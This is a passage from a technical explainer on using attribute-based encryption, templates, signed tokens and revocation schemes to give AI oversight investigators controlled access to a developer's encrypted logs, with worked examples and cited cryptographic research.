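Few organisations use ABE. Chase and Agrawal called deployment "very slow" in 2017 and blamed the lack of a scheme that was both efficient and practical. Hu made a similar observation in 2023 and noted that common office software still didn't include ABE. Programmers can find working code, such as *abe_gpsw 0.6.7*, a Rust library that implements the 2006 scheme on a modern elliptic curve.

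Quantum computers are a longer-term worry. Venema (2023), in *ABE Squared*, calls pairing-based ABE the most established kind but warns that it is not secure against quantum attacks. According to Hu, the few alternatives built to resist these attacks have only selective security and need impractically large parameters. A log can stay sensitive for many years, and someone who copies the encrypted records now could keep them until a quantum computer can decrypt them. Developers should therefore be careful about spreading copies, even though Ben can't open most of the records today.

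### What the log writer can still hide

With KP-ABE, whoever writes the log does not choose who can read it. Hu presents this as a drawback, because a data owner can influence access only by choosing labels and otherwise has "no choice but to trust the key issuer". In AI oversight, this is often an advantage, because the developer is the data owner and an investigation is more credible if the developer doesn't decide how much each investigator can read.

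The developer still chooses the labels, so it can hide R5 from Dev by leaving off the incident tag. A false label can also expose a record. If someone wrongly adds "tool call" to R2, Ben can read the user data in it.

Visible labels make some of this easier to detect and correct. If Dev has a copy of the encrypted log, Dev can see that R5 is a monitoring alert from week 29, even without the incident tag. The authority can then issue a key for "monitoring alert AND week 29", and Dev can check R5 without the developer's help. The 2004 log hides its keywords, so Dev would have seen only an unidentified record. But KP-ABE labels must not contain secrets. A label with a user's name would reveal that person's activity to anyone with a copy of the log.

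A dishonest developer could also attach the right labels but calculate part of the encrypted record incorrectly. Ben's key would then fail on a record it should open, so he would know something was wrong. But he would get no warning if a record's contents were false or a record was missing. Anyone can encrypt with the public values, so a successful decryption doesn't prove that the record came from the developer. The developer has to sign each record separately.

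Readers can misuse their keys too. Ben can derive a narrower key for a colleague or an AI agent, or copy his own. Hu observes that a basic ABE key contains nothing that identifies its user, so investigators can't trace a leaked copy to Ben. He can also read R1 many times without leaving an entry in a read log. His key doesn't expire unless the policy or a system of key updates sets an end date.

### Who holds the main key

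The key authority can read every record it can get hold of. It could issue itself a key for any policy, but it doesn't need to. It knows t_i and y, so it can take one of the values stored with a record and compute the mask directly:

`(T_i^s)^(1 / t_i) = g^s`
`e(g^s, g)^y = Y^s`

A thief who steals the main key can do the same, which makes the authority an attractive target. If a private key leaks, it may also be hard to tell whether the reader or the authority leaked it. Hu mentions that an authority with a fixed set of users can destroy the main secret once everyone has a key. That would not work for oversight, because new investigators such as Chloe keep arriving.

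The developer could be the authority. It wrote the records, so it would gain little power to read them, and user data and trade secrets would stay under its control. But it could refuse Ben a key, delay issuing one, or give him one with a narrower policy than he was promised. The arrangement would suit Ana and other internal staff. It could also work for outside evaluators whose access already depends on the developer's consent, if the agreement states each policy in writing and the evaluators test their keys when they receive them.

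If a regulator held the main key instead, the developer could no longer block Dev by withholding a key. But the regulator could read everything in any encrypted log it obtained, which fits badly with the duty in Article 78 of the EU AI Act to request only strictly necessary data. If the developer kept the encrypted records and sent them only on request, the regulator couldn't browse freely, but the developer could again hold records back.

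Splitting the authority reduces both risks. The log writer could divide each record's symmetric key into three shares on a straight line, as for a policy that requires two of three labels, and encrypt each share under a different authority's public values. The authorities could be, for example, the developer, the regulator and an independent body, and any two of them could give a reader access. Neither the regulator nor the independent body could read the log alone, and the developer couldn't keep Dev out if the other two agreed. The writer would do about three times as much encryption. The two authorities in *ABEAT* took 24.35 milliseconds in total to generate their parts of a key for one attribute, so issuing the keys needn't be slow.

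The authorities would have to agree on each reader's policy, because splitting the role can bring back collusion. Suppose the developer gives Ben a key for all tool calls, while the regulator gives Chloe one for everything from week 29. Ben can recover the developer's share of R3's key and Chloe the regulator's, so together they can open a record that neither could open alone. Designs with several authorities, such as the one in *User Collusion Avoidance Scheme for Privacy-Preserving Decentralized Key-Policy Attribute-Based Encryption*, are meant to prevent this cryptographically. With only two or three authorities, a shared, signed list of policies would be simpler, and an auditor could check it.

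## Policy in the record: ciphertext-policy encryption

With key-policy encryption, whoever issues the keys decides who can read what. Ciphertext-policy attribute-based encryption (CP-ABE) gives that decision to whoever encrypts the record. Each record carries a policy specifying which attributes a reader must have, and each reader's key contains certified attributes such as employer, role or clearance. A key can decrypt any record if its attributes satisfy that record's policy.

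Bethencourt, Sahai and Waters published the first construction in *Ciphertext-Policy Attribute-Based Encryption* (2007). They wanted people who encrypt data to choose its readers themselves, without trusting a key issuer to choose well. In their example, the head of an FBI bribery investigation encrypts a memo for public corruption staff in Knoxville or San Francisco, for senior managers, and for one named consultant. She doesn't need a list of the staff, and she can store the memo on any server because the server can't decrypt it.

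R2, the reasoning transcript with user data, might carry this policy:

`(developer staff AND safety team)`
`OR (outside evaluator AND cleared for user data)`

Ana's key has the attributes "developer staff" and "safety team", so it opens R2. Ben's key at first has only "outside evaluator", so it doesn't. Once Ben gets his clearance, the key authority issues him a key with both attributes, and he can open R2 without any change to the record. His new key also opens every other record with the same policy, including records from before his clearance and records unrelated to his investigation.

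### The 2007 construction

During setup, the key authority picks two secret numbers, α and β. It publishes g^β and e(g, g)^α and keeps β and g^α as the main key. A public hash function H turns the text of any attribute into a group element, so the authority doesn't have to list all possible attributes in advance, which the 2006 key-policy scheme required.

To encrypt R2, the log writer picks a random number s and splits it into shares, as a key-policy authority does with its secret y. Both sides of the OR receive s itself, and each AND divides s into two shares on a straight line. The encrypted R2 contains the policy in readable form and the values below. M is again the short message that yields the key to the record's contents, and q_x is the share for condition x.

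`M · e(g, g)^(α·s)`
`g^(β·s)`
`g^(q_x) and H(x)^(q_x), for each condition x`

For each reader's key, the authority picks a new random number r, and a further random number r_j for each attribute j. The key consists of:

`D = g^((α + r) / β)`
`g^r · H(j)^(r_j) and g^(r_j), for each attribute j`

Ben's software then opens R2 in three steps:

1. For each condition he satisfies, it pairs the two parts of his key with the matching parts of the record and divides one result by the other. The hash values cancel out and leave e(g, g)^(r·q_x).
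2. It combines these results by Lagrange interpolation into e(g, g)^(r·s).
3. It pairs D with g^(β·s), which gives e(g, g)^((α + r)·s), and divides this by the result of step 2. That leaves e(g, g)^(α·s), the mask on M.

In a key-policy scheme, two readers can't pool their shares because each reader's shares come from a different line. In CP-ABE the shares are in the record, so every reader works with the same ones, and the number r prevents pooling instead. It multiplies every share a reader recovers, and only that reader's D can remove it.

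For example, suppose s is 4, α is 6, and all arithmetic is modulo 11. The log writer draws the line 4 + 2x for the developer's side of the policy, which gives the shares 6 and 8. It draws the line 4 + 5x for the evaluator's side, which gives the shares 9 and 3. The mask on M has the exponent 6 · 4 = 24, which is 2 modulo 11, so a reader who ends up with the exponent 2 can open the record.

Suppose also that Dev's key has the attributes "regulator" and "cleared for user data". Before Ben is cleared, neither he nor Dev can open R2 alone, but together they hold both attributes required of an evaluator.

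| Keys in use | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, r = 3 | 3 · 6 = 7 and 3 · 8 = 2 | 2 · 7 − 2 = 1 | 4 · (6 + 3) − 1 = 2 |
| Ben after clearance, r = 7 | 7 · 9 = 8 and 7 · 3 = 10 | 2 · 8 − 10 = 6 | 4 · (6 + 7) − 6 = 2 |
| Ben before clearance, r = 5, with Dev, r = 2 | 5 · 9 = 1 and 2 · 3 = 6 | 2 · 1 − 6 = 7 | 4 · (6 + 5) − 7 = 4 |

Ben and Dev get 4 if they use Ben's D in the last step and 3 if they use Dev's, so they can't recover M. For the same reason, the authority can't send Ben an extra key part when he gets his clearance unless it has kept his old r. Otherwise it has to replace the whole key.

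### What each condition costs

Each condition in a policy adds two group elements to the encrypted record and two exponentiations (raising a group element to a power) to the work of encrypting it. Each attribute likewise adds two group elements to a reader's key and two exponentiations to the work of generating it. Decrypting a record takes two pairings for each condition the software uses, plus one more.

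Bethencourt and colleagues measured about 6.4 milliseconds for an exponentiation and 5.5 for a pairing on a 3.2 GHz Pentium 4. At those speeds, R2's four conditions would take about 51 milliseconds of exponentiation, and Ana's five pairings would take about 28 milliseconds. In their tests, encryption time grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of conditions and stayed under three seconds for 100. Decryption time varied more because it depends on which conditions a reader meets, but it stayed under 0.14 seconds.

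Numbers and dates take several conditions each. The scheme writes a number in binary and gives the key one attribute for each digit, so a key with the value 9 (1001) has four. The policy "less than 11" becomes "first digit 0, OR (second digit 0 AND (third digit 0 OR fourth digit 0))". With this method, the log writer can require a key whose end date is no earlier than the record's date. If Ben's key ends on 31 August, it opens records dated up to that day, even if he uses it in November, but none from September.

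The 2007 security proof covers only attackers who use nothing but the mathematical group's standard operations, a limitation the researchers acknowledged. *Ciphertext-Policy Attribute-Based Encryption* (Waters, 2008) followed with three constructions whose proofs rest on specific assumptions about pairings. *FAME*, a faster and fully secure scheme by Chase and Agrawal, also has a ciphertext-policy version.

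ETSI, a European telecommunications standards body, published a standard for both forms of ABE in 2018. The 2021 edition, *TS 103 532*, specifies two schemes of each form, including both versions of *FAME*. It requires software to be able to extract the policy from a ciphertext-policy record, so an overseer who can't open a record can still see who it is meant for.

### Portunus: deciding where a key may work

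Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites, has used CP-ABE at scale since 2022. When a browser opens a secure connection, the website proves its identity with a private key, and Cloudflare needs that key to respond on its customers' behalf. Some customers allow their keys to be used only in certain places, such as the European Union or data centres with extra physical security. *Portunus* (Ladd, Verma and colleagues, 2023) describes the system that enforces these limits across more than 400 data centres.

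A central server that checked every use of a key would have slowed connections, and its failure would have affected the whole network. Cloudflare could instead have encrypted each customer's key separately for every permitted data centre, but storage would have grown with the number of data centres. It would also have had to encrypt the keys again whenever a new data centre opened.

Cloudflare's earlier system, Geo Key Manager, combined identity-based encryption with a method for encrypting to groups. It wasn't collusion-resistant, so machines could pool their keys to open something none of them could open alone. It also recognised only regions, so for customers who wanted to name a country, Cloudflare kept a fixed list of cities. It rarely updated the list, so new data centres in those countries went unused.

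In Portunus, each machine gets an ABE key with attributes such as its country and region, and each customer chooses a policy. Cloudflare creates an ordinary key pair for each policy, called a policy key, and encrypts customers' keys with it. ABE protects only the private half of the policy key. Every machine receives all the encrypted material. A machine that can decrypt the policy key keeps it in memory, and a machine that can't forwards the request to the nearest data centre that can.

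Ladd and colleagues write that Portunus handles millions of requests a second. In the week of December 2022 that they sampled, Portunus and its predecessor together served about 100,000 a second, and roughly 80 percent of these needed no forwarding. The researchers also compared their ABE scheme with two ordinary public-key methods on an Apple M1 computer. They used policies with 50 attributes, far more than Cloudflare needs:

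| | RSA-2048 | X25519 | ABE, 50 attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating a key | 180 ms | 0.061 ms | 701 ms |
| Encrypting 23 bytes | 0.209 ms | 0.096 ms | 364 ms |
| Decrypting 23 bytes | 1.47 ms | 0.046 ms | 30.1 ms |
| Bytes added to the message | 233 | 48 | 19,475 |

At these rates, encrypting the 70,000 agent messages from the Hugging Face investigation one by one would take about seven hours and add almost 1.4 gigabytes. Decrypting them would take 35 minutes. A developer could avoid most of this overhead by using one policy key per record type per week. But a reader who obtained one of these keys could open everything under it, and could pass on a single short key instead of thousands of records.

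Policies in Portunus can use NOT, which the 2007 scheme can only imitate by adding a separate "not" version of every attribute. A machine satisfies "country: not Japan" only if its key names some other country. Without this rule, a key issued before Cloudflare introduced the "country" label would pass automatically. A developer could also use NOT to write "employer: not a rival developer", and an evaluator whose key named no employer would not satisfy it. Each key can hold only one value per label, so an evaluator with two employers would need two keys.

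Portunus shows that CP-ABE can work in a busy commercial system, but it took a small team several person-years. Geo Key Manager was so complex that Cloudflare's engineers lacked confidence in running it, which had delayed its rollout. Ladd and colleagues also report that some customers may worry about encrypted keys being stored in countries their policies exclude. AI developers would probably raise the same objection to giving outsiders copies of encrypted logs.

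The trust relationships are simpler at Cloudflare than in AI oversight. Cloudflare encrypts the keys, issues the machines' attributes and runs the machines, and its customers rely on it to do all three honestly. The readers are Cloudflare's own machines, so Portunus doesn't need to handle the case where a company wants to keep its readers out.

### Giving auditors access to a provider's logs

*A Technique for Enhanced Provision of Appropriate Access to Evidence* (Agudo, El Kaafarani and colleagues, 2016) covers access by auditors and data-protection authorities to logs that show how cloud companies handle personal data. It requires that the logs stay confidential, that different readers get different views of them, and that a trustworthy record show who read what and when. It compares CP-ABE with proxy re-encryption, in which an intermediary converts an encrypted file from one person's key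 to another's without reading it.

In the CP-ABE design, the logging software sets a policy for each entry when encrypting it, so one encrypted copy serves every permitted reader. The example policy admits the person the data is about and any auditor who is both located in the EU and accredited by the British Standards Institution.

With proxy re-encryption, Ben's access to R1 would work like this:

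1. The developer encrypts R1 with its own public key.
2. When it decides to admit Ben, it uses its private key and Ben's public key to compute a re-encryption key, and gives this to the log server.
3. Ben asks for R1. The server uses the re-encryption key to convert R1 into a form that Ben's private key can open, and logs his request.
4. Ben decrypts R1 on his own computer.

This re-encryption key works on every record the developer has encrypted. A conditional version adds a tag, such as "tool call, week 28", to each record and each re-encryption key, and a key converts only records with a matching tag.

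Agudo and colleagues conclude that both methods keep the logs confidential, but that CP-ABE fully supports different views while conditional proxy re-encryption does so only partly. Its tags have to match exactly, like keywords in the 2004 searchable log, so they can't express a policy with several alternatives.

Proxy re-encryption makes reads easier to track than CP-ABE does. Ben can't read R1 until the server converts it, so the server can log every first read, and protected hardware could combine the conversion and the log entry into one step. The CP-ABE design also has a component that logs requests for encrypted entries, but if Ben gets a copy of the encrypted log from a colleague, he can open it without making a request.

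The drawbacks the study lists for CP-ABE are mostly administrative. A trusted party must certify readers' attributes, everyone must use the same terms for them, and changing the policy requires encrypting the log again. These are arguments about designs on paper, since the study reports no implementation or measurements.

The study also assumes that the cloud company follows the agreed procedure, even if it might try to read things it shouldn't, but a developer under investigation might not follow it. With proxy re-encryption, the developer can refuse to compute Ben's re-encryption key, though Ben will at least notice the refusal. With CP-ABE, the developer can write a policy that excludes Ben before he asks for anything.

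### The two forms side by side

| | Key-policy ABE | Ciphertext-policy ABE |
|---|---|---|
| Who fixes the policy | The key authority | Whoever encrypts the record, usually the developer's logging software |
| When | On issuing a reader's key | On writing the record |
| What the writer must know | What the record is about | Which kinds of reader should have it |
| What the encrypted record reveals | Its labels, but not who can read it | Its policy, and so the kinds of reader it admits |
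| What a new question costs | A new key, if the labels can express the question | A new key, if existing policies already make the distinction; otherwise a new policy on every affected record |

An encrypted record's policy can reveal something about its contents. If the policy lets only the legal and incident response teams decrypt R5, anyone with a copy can guess that the record concerns an incident. Hu notes that data owners can hide their policies by masking attributes. Masking protects secrets, but it would also stop an overseer from noticing that a policy excludes someone.

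New questions are a bigger problem for CP-ABE. If Ben asks in week 31 for all monitoring alerts from week 29, a new key will let him read R5 only if R5's policy already allows alert reviewers or week 29 reviewers. If it allows only the legal team, somebody has to encrypt R5 again.

The log writer could prepare for such questions by copying each record's labels into its policy. R1 would then require the attributes "tool-call reviewer" and "week 28 reviewer", and R4 would require "reasoning reviewer" and "week 29 reviewer". But if Ben takes over Chloe's work, a single key with all four attributes would repeat the error of the simple server rule by also opening R2 and R3. The authority should instead give him a separate key for each assignment. Each key has its own r, so he can't combine them.

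### When the developer writes the policy

In AI oversight, the developer's logging software usually encrypts the records, so CP-ABE lets the company under examination decide who can read the evidence. The company could give R5 the policy "developer staff AND legal team", and Dev's key would fail to decrypt the record even though the key was genuine and Dev had a legal right to read it. Under KP-ABE, the company would have to mislabel R5 to block Dev, and a false label is a clearer breach of the rules than a restrictive policy.

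Dev has one way around this if an independent body is the key authority. That body can issue a key with any attributes, including "developer staff" and "legal team", and use it to open R5. The key would also open everything else reserved for the developer's lawyers, including privileged advice, so issuing such a key would be a poor routine solution.

CP-ABE still makes sense for evaluators whose access depends on the developer's consent. The developer knows which transcripts contain user data or a confidential training method, and it can restrict those without needing a key authority to understand them. The evaluators can also check the visible policies against their agreement with the developer.

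#### A template from a third party

A regulator or standards body could write the policies in advance, in a table that assigns one to each type of record. The developer's software would look up the policy for a type such as "monitoring alert" instead of composing its own. Anyone holding the encrypted log could check each record's policy against the table. Each record would also contain a hash of the table to show which version applied, as in Oswal's system for classifying fields.

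A template prevents quiet changes to individual policies, but the developer still chooses each record's type. If it files R5 under "server diagnostics" and the template reserves diagnostics for engineers, the comparison shows no mismatch. The template should therefore have few types and give an overseer access by default to records of unknown type.

Some cryptographic work limits the writer directly. *Cross-Domain Attribute-Based Access Control Encryption* (Sedaghat and Preneel, 2021) builds on schemes whose rules control who may encrypt data as well as who may decrypt it. Such schemes can prevent a writer from sending data to a forbidden reader. AI oversight needs the opposite guarantee, that a writer can't exclude a required reader.

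#### A clause for the overseer in every record

A simpler way to guarantee access is to require that every policy end with the same alternative:

`... OR oversight inspector`

Cloudflare has a similar rule for a different reason. It requires that at least two large data centres be able to open every customer's key, because an outage could otherwise take down the website of a customer whose policy is too strict.

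Software can find the clause in the readable policy, but a dishonest developer could include the words and compute the values behind them incorrectly. The 2007 construction makes this detectable. If x is the inspector's clause, its share q_x should be s itself, and anyone can test that with two equations that use only public values and parts of the record:

`e(g^(q_x), H(x)) = e(g, H(x)^(q_x))`
`e(g^(q_x), g^β) = e(g, g^(β·s))`

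If the first equation holds, both parts of the clause contain the same share and the right attribute. If the second also holds, that share is s, so an inspector's key will recover the same M as Ana's. An independent storage company could test every record this way on arrival and reject those that failed, without being able to read any. The four pairings would take about 22 milliseconds on the Pentium from 2007, and the clause adds only one condition to each policy.

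The test can't show that M opens the contents or that the contents are true. If the developer corrupts M, Ana can't read the record either, but she may have a readable copy elsewhere. An inspector should therefore also open a random sample of records. Neither check covers records that never reach the storage company.

The clause also gives the inspector too much access. A key with the attribute "oversight inspector" opens every record the developer has logged, including all the user data, so anyone who stole that one key could read everything. Such broad access is hard to reconcile with the EU AI Act's limit to strictly necessary data.

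Requiring two organisations to agree would reduce the danger, but the policy "regulator AND independent auditor" doesn't work if each organisation has its own key, because collusion resistance prevents them from combining their keys to open the record. The authority would have to wait until both had approved a case and then issue a single key with both attributes. That key would open every record with this clause, so the two organisations would also have to control its use.

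#### Two policies at once

*Dual-Policy Attribute Based Encryption* (Attrapadung and Imai, 2009) proposes dual-policy ABE, in which each record carries labels and a policy about its readers, and each key carries the reader's attributes and a policy about records. A key opens a record only if the reader's attributes satisfy the record's policy and the record's labels satisfy the key's policy.

Suppose R2 has the labels "reasoning transcript" and "week 28" and the same policy as before. Ben's key has the attributes "outside evaluator" and "cleared for user data", and the policy "tool call AND week 28". Ben's attributes satisfy R2's policy, but R2's labels don't satisfy his key's policy, so he can't read it. His clearance no longer lets him read every transcript with user data. If he later needs the transcripts from week 28 for his investigation, the authority can issue him a key with a wider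 policy without changing the records.

Cryptographers have several ways to build such schemes. In Miyaji and Tran's *Constant-Ciphertext-Size Dual Policy Attribute Based Encryption* (2012), the encrypted record stays the same size however many labels and conditions it has. Attrapadung and Yamada's *Duality in ABE* (2015) shows how to convert certain key-policy schemes into ciphertext-policy ones and vice versa, and extends the method to dual policies.

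Dual policies are good at preventing over-reading, but they let both the developer, through the record, and the key authority, through the key, shut a reader out. Adding the inspector's clause to the record's policy would stop the developer from using that policy to shut Dev out. The policy in Dev's key could then limit access to records with the incident tag, so the key would no longer open the whole log. But the developer could still hide R5 from Dev by leaving off the tag, as it could with key-policy encryption alone.

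## Revocation: what can be taken back

Suppose Ben's investigation has grown, and he is now allowed to read every tool call from week 28 until the investigation closes at the end of week 35, on 30 August. The developer then wants to end his access. That could mean blocking him from reading tool calls the agents have not yet written, blocking him from stored ones he has not yet opened, or recalling the ones he has already read or copied.

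Cryptographers use "revocation" for blocking access to old records or to new ones. *An Efficient Method for Realizing Contractions of Access Structures in Cloud Storage* (2023) defines it as removing a user's ability to decrypt something they could decrypt before. Chiu (2026), in *Revocation-Ready CP-ABE Key Management for Blockchain-Based IoT Data Sharing*, promises only to deny a revoked reader access to newly published keys, and calls this forward revocation. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Revocable Attribute-Based Encryption with Data Integrity for Internet of Things*, use the similar term "forward security" for a guarantee that covers both old and new records. Anyone choosing a "revocable" system should check which records it covers.

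### Copies

No access-control scheme can recall a record that someone has read or copied. Chiu acknowledges this limit and adds that revocation can't take back keys a reader has already obtained.

Cryptographers have found a partial exception called certified deletion, in which someone who holds an encrypted record proves that they have destroyed it. *Registered Attribute-Based Encryption with Publicly Verifiable Certified Deletion, Everlasting Security, and More* (2026) combines it with a form of ABE in which readers generate their own keys. The holder of an ordinary file could always keep a copy, so certified deletion generally relies on quantum states, which can't be copied. It also applies only to encrypted records that the holder hasn't opened, so it couldn't take back what Ben learned from reading R1.

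A developer can reduce copying by having overseers read records on its premises. In its summer pilot, for example, OpenAI issued devices that never left the building. Overseers still leave with notes and memories, but a few pages of notes expose much less than 70,000 messages. But the developer then controls when and where they read. The August investigators received a more complete set of transcripts only on their last visit, and an employee who accompanies evaluators can see which records interest them.

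A ban on export is weaker because it depends mostly on the reader's honesty. The developer can disable downloads and printing, but it can't stop someone from photographing a screen. A contract can include penalties for a breach, which matters to an organisation such as METR that needs developers to invite it back. But a contract doesn't protect the records from a thief who breaks into an investigator's laptop.

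Both measures also take evidence away from the overseer. If the developer alters R1 in October, Ben could prove it with a copy from August. As a compromise, the developer could let him take out a salted hash of each record he reads. Hashes of all 70,000 agent messages from the Hugging Face investigation would fill about 2.2 megabytes and reveal none of the text. In a dispute, the developer would have to produce the record and its salt, and an arbitrator could hash them and compare the result with Ben's hash.

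### Deleting a permission at a server

Blocking access is simplest where a server checks permissions on every read. If Ana removes Ben from the tool-call team, his next request fails, whatever the record's date. But many servers skip part of the check to save time, and each shortcut can leave Ben with some access after his removal.

One shortcut is a signed token. When Ben logs in, the server gives him a token that is good for tool calls until a set time. Other machines accept it after checking the signature and the time, without looking up whether Ana has since changed his access. If tokens last an hour, Ben can keep reading for up to an hour after she removes him. Shorter lifetimes reduce this delay but require more renewals, and Ben can't keep reading if the central server is down when his token expires.

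How long an access token should last depends on how fast the reader works. A person might open 20 records in an hour, while an AI agent on a fast connection could fetch all 70,000 messages before even a five-minute token expired. Tokens for AI agents should also limit the number of records, or the server should recheck the permission for every batch.

Servers also save time by reusing earlier answers. If a server found a minute ago that Ben may read R1, it can skip the lookup when he asks again. Keypad similarly keeps keys for 100 seconds. Large systems keep copies of their permissions in many data centres, and some copies may be a few seconds behind.

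A delay of a few seconds rarely matters for old records, because Ben could have read them just before Ana removed him. It can matter a lot for new ones. Pang and colleagues, who described Google's Zanzibar system, call this the "new enemy" problem. It arises when a server applies an old permission to new content:

1. At 12:00:00, Ana removes Ben from the team.
2. At 12:00:02, a colleague who knows that Ben has gone adds a confidential record, R6, to the team's folder.
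3. At 12:00:03, Ben asks for R6. His request reaches a data centre whose copy of the permissions dates from 11:59:58.
4. The server finds Ben on the team and sends him R6, which nobody ever meant him to see.

Zanzibar prevents this by recording when someone saved the content. When the colleague saves R6, the application gets a token from Zanzibar that encodes the time, and stores the token with the record. Pang and colleagues call this token a zookie. The application includes it in every later check on R6, and Zanzibar must then use permissions at least as recent as the token. The data centre in step 4 would have to consult newer permissions and would refuse Ben. The slightly old copy is recent enough for R1, which the developer saved in July, so most checks stay fast.

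The method needs timestamps that order changes correctly across all data centres. Google gets these from its Spanner database. A small oversight store can do without such timestamps by keeping one copy of the permissions and checking it at every read.

### Expiry dates in keys

With ABE, no server is there to refuse Ben, so any limit has to be in the keys and records. In the key-policy form, Ben's policy can list the weeks it covers:

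`tool call AND (week 28 OR week 29 OR ... OR week 35)`

In the ciphertext-policy form, each record can test an expiry attribute in the reader's key. A tool call from week 36 would carry this policy:

`tool-call reviewer AND key's last week is 36 or later`

Ben's key has the attribute "last week: 35", so it doesn't open the record.

Both forms stop Ben from reading future records but not stored ones, because they limit the dates of the records rather than the dates on which he can read them.

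The authority also has to know the end date when it issues the key. If Ben leaves his employer in week 31, his key keeps opening new records for another four weeks. The authority could issue weekly keys and stop when he leaves, but it would then have to make a new key for every reader every week.

### Updating every key except Ben's

Boldyreva, Goyal and Kumar published a more efficient method in 2008. Sahai, Seyalioglu and Waters extended it in 2012 in *Dynamic Credentials and Ciphertext Delegation for Attribute-Based Encryption*. Each reader has a long-lived key, and the authority regularly publishes an update. A reader needs both the key and a recent enough update to open a record. Each update works for every reader except those the authority has revoked.

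To do this, it arranges the readers in a binary tree. Suppose there are eight, with Ben as number 3 and Chloe as number 6. The tree contains these groups:

`everyone: 1–8`
`halves: 1–4, 5–8`
`pairs: 1–2, 3–4, 5–6, 7–8`
`single readers: 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8`

Each reader's key has one part for every group that includes the reader. Ben has parts for 1–8, 1–4, 3–4 and 3, and Chloe has parts for 1–8, 5–8, 5–6 and 6. Until the authority revokes someone, it publishes a single update that everyone can use, for the group 1–8.

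When the authority revokes Ben, it instead publishes updates for 1–2, 4 and 5–8, which together include everyone except him. Chloe combines the update for 5–8 with her key part for that group. Ben has no key part for any of the three groups, so he can't use the new updates even if he finds them on a public website. Without the tree, the authority would need seven updates, one for each remaining reader.

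If r of N readers are revoked, the authority needs at most about r · log2(N/r) updates. With 1,024 readers and 10 revoked, that is 10 · log2(102.4), or about 67, instead of 1,014. The reduction is much smaller in a small group. With 16 readers and four revoked, the authority might need eight updates instead of 12. A developer with a few dozen overseers would gain little from the tree unless it also gave each of their AI agents a separate key.

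On its own, this method blocks access only to future records. The newest update also opens older records, so Chloe needs to keep only that update. But if Ben keeps the last update he was able to use, he can still open every record his policy covers that was written up to that time.

### Closing stored records without a secret key

Sahai and colleagues wanted to revoke access to those older records as well. They give the example of a dismissed employee who keeps his key, knows the company's systems, and breaks into the database to decrypt files he once had permission to read. The company could decrypt and re-encrypt everything whenever someone leaves, but that would bring secret keys into contact with the database, the part of the system most exposed to attack. Their method, ciphertext delegation, lets a storage server use only public values to tighten the conditions for decrypting a record.

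In the 2006 key-policy scheme, removing a label from a record never lets anyone in, but it may shut someone out. R1 contains the masked message M · Y^s and one value for each label, T_toolcall^s and T_week28^s. To remove a label, the server takes three steps:

1. It deletes the value for that label.
2. It picks a new random number s'.
3. It multiplies M · Y^s by Y^s' and each remaining T_i^s by T_i^s'.

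The result encrypts the same M with fewer labels and the random number s + s'. Without s', several narrowed versions of a record would share the same randomness, and the security proof would no longer cover them.

For revocation, Sahai and colleagues add labels for the time, written in binary. Suppose the system has eight periods, numbered 0 to 7, or 000 to 111. Ben's update for period 5 requires the digits 1, 0 and 1. A record written in period 5 has to open with the updates for periods 5, 6 and 7, so the log writer stores two encrypted versions of M, both with the record's ordinary labels:

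| Version | Labels for the time | Opens with the update for |
|---|---|---|
| A | first digit 1, second 0, third 1 | period 5 |
| B | first digit 1, second 1, third 0, third 1 | periods 6 and 7 |

The authority revokes Ben at the end of period 5, so Chloe can use the update for period 6 but he can't. The server then deletes version A and gives version B a new random number. Ben can't open version B because his last update requires the label "second digit 0", which version B doesn't have. When period 7 begins, the server removes the label "third digit 0", which shuts out anyone whose last update was for period 6. The server doesn't need any information about whom the authority revoked.

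The number of versions grows slowly. If each period lasts a week, 1,024 periods cover almost 20 years, and no record needs more than 10 versions at a time.

Ciphertext delegation fails if an old version survives. If the server keeps version A in a backup that Ben can reach, or if he downloaded the encrypted log in August, his old key and update still open that copy. This complicates giving encrypted copies to overseers or storage companies so that the developer can't delete evidence, because every copy has to be updated and someone has to trust its holder to destroy the old version.

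Ben could also save the symmetric keys. ABE protects only the short M, which is used to obtain the symmetric key for the record's contents, and ciphertext delegation doesn't change that key. During the investigation he could save the keys to 70,000 messages in a file of about 2.2 megabytes, without keeping the messages. After losing his access, he would need only the encrypted contents to read them. *On the Practicality of Cryptographically Enforcing Dynamic Access Control Policies* (Garrison, Shull and colleagues, 2016) considers it unreasonable to assume that a reader wouldn't do this. To stop him, someone who can decrypt the contents has to encrypt them again with a new key.

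### What revocation cost on real role data

Garrison and colleagues studied how much work it would take an ordinary organisation to change permissions on encrypted files it stores with a cloud company. They designed two systems for role-based access, one using identity-based encryption and the other ordinary public-key encryption. In both, each file has a symmetric key, each role has a key that decrypts the symmetric keys of its files, and each member of a role has an encrypted copy of that role's key. They chose simple methods so that their results would set a lower limit on the work required by more expressive ones such as ABE.

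To remove Ben from a role, an administrator has to do the following:

1. Make a new role key and encrypt it for each remaining member.
2. Encrypt the existing file keys again with the new role key.
3. Make a new symmetric key for each of the role's files, for use when someone next changes the file, and encrypt it for every role that may read the file.

The researchers simulated this work on six sets of real role data, including a university's access system, several firewalls and a list of healthcare permissions from the US Veterans Administration. Each set had between 35 and 493 users. The researchers ran 100 one-month simulations on each set, with about 0.6 to 2.2 administrative changes a day. Revocations made up 0 to 30 percent of these changes.

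Removing a permission from a role took several encryptions, but removing a person took hundreds or thousands on average. A removal required new keys for about 10 files at the university and for tens or hundreds at most of the other organisations. Even when only 5 to 10 percent of changes were revocations, an organisation often needed thousands of encryptions a month. Garrison and colleagues concluded that the overhead was "likely prohibitive" wherever permissions change even a little.

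That conclusion seems too pessimistic for AI oversight. A removal usually took more than 2 seconds of computing on a workstation of the time, and often more than 20 for some datasets. The researchers call this "not exceedingly huge", although these times leave out storage, network traffic and the problems that arise when several people make changes at once. A developer that ends a few investigators' access each month could easily spend 20 seconds of computing on each.

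Revoking access to a large log would take more computation. Suppose Ben's role has five members and can open 70,000 messages, each with its own key and each available to three roles. By the researchers' formula, removing him takes about 280,000 encryptions, or up to 38 minutes with the fastest scheme they evaluated. If all the messages share one key, removing him takes about nine encryptions, but he would have needed to save only that key to open them all.

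The estimates also leave out work that a log would need. To save effort, Garrison and colleagues let each file keep its old encryption until someone next edits it. That suits office documents, but nobody should edit a log record, so Ben's saved keys would work indefinitely. The developer would have to re-encrypt the contents as soon as it revokes his access. In the simulations with the most revocations, immediate re-encryption increased the number of file encryptions by less than 1 percent at the university, but by 12 and 63 percent in two other datasets.

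Revocation in key-policy ABE would require still more changes. According to Garrison and colleagues, the developer would have to re-encrypt every record that Ben's key could open, give the affected labels new versions, and issue new keys to all readers whose policies use those labels.

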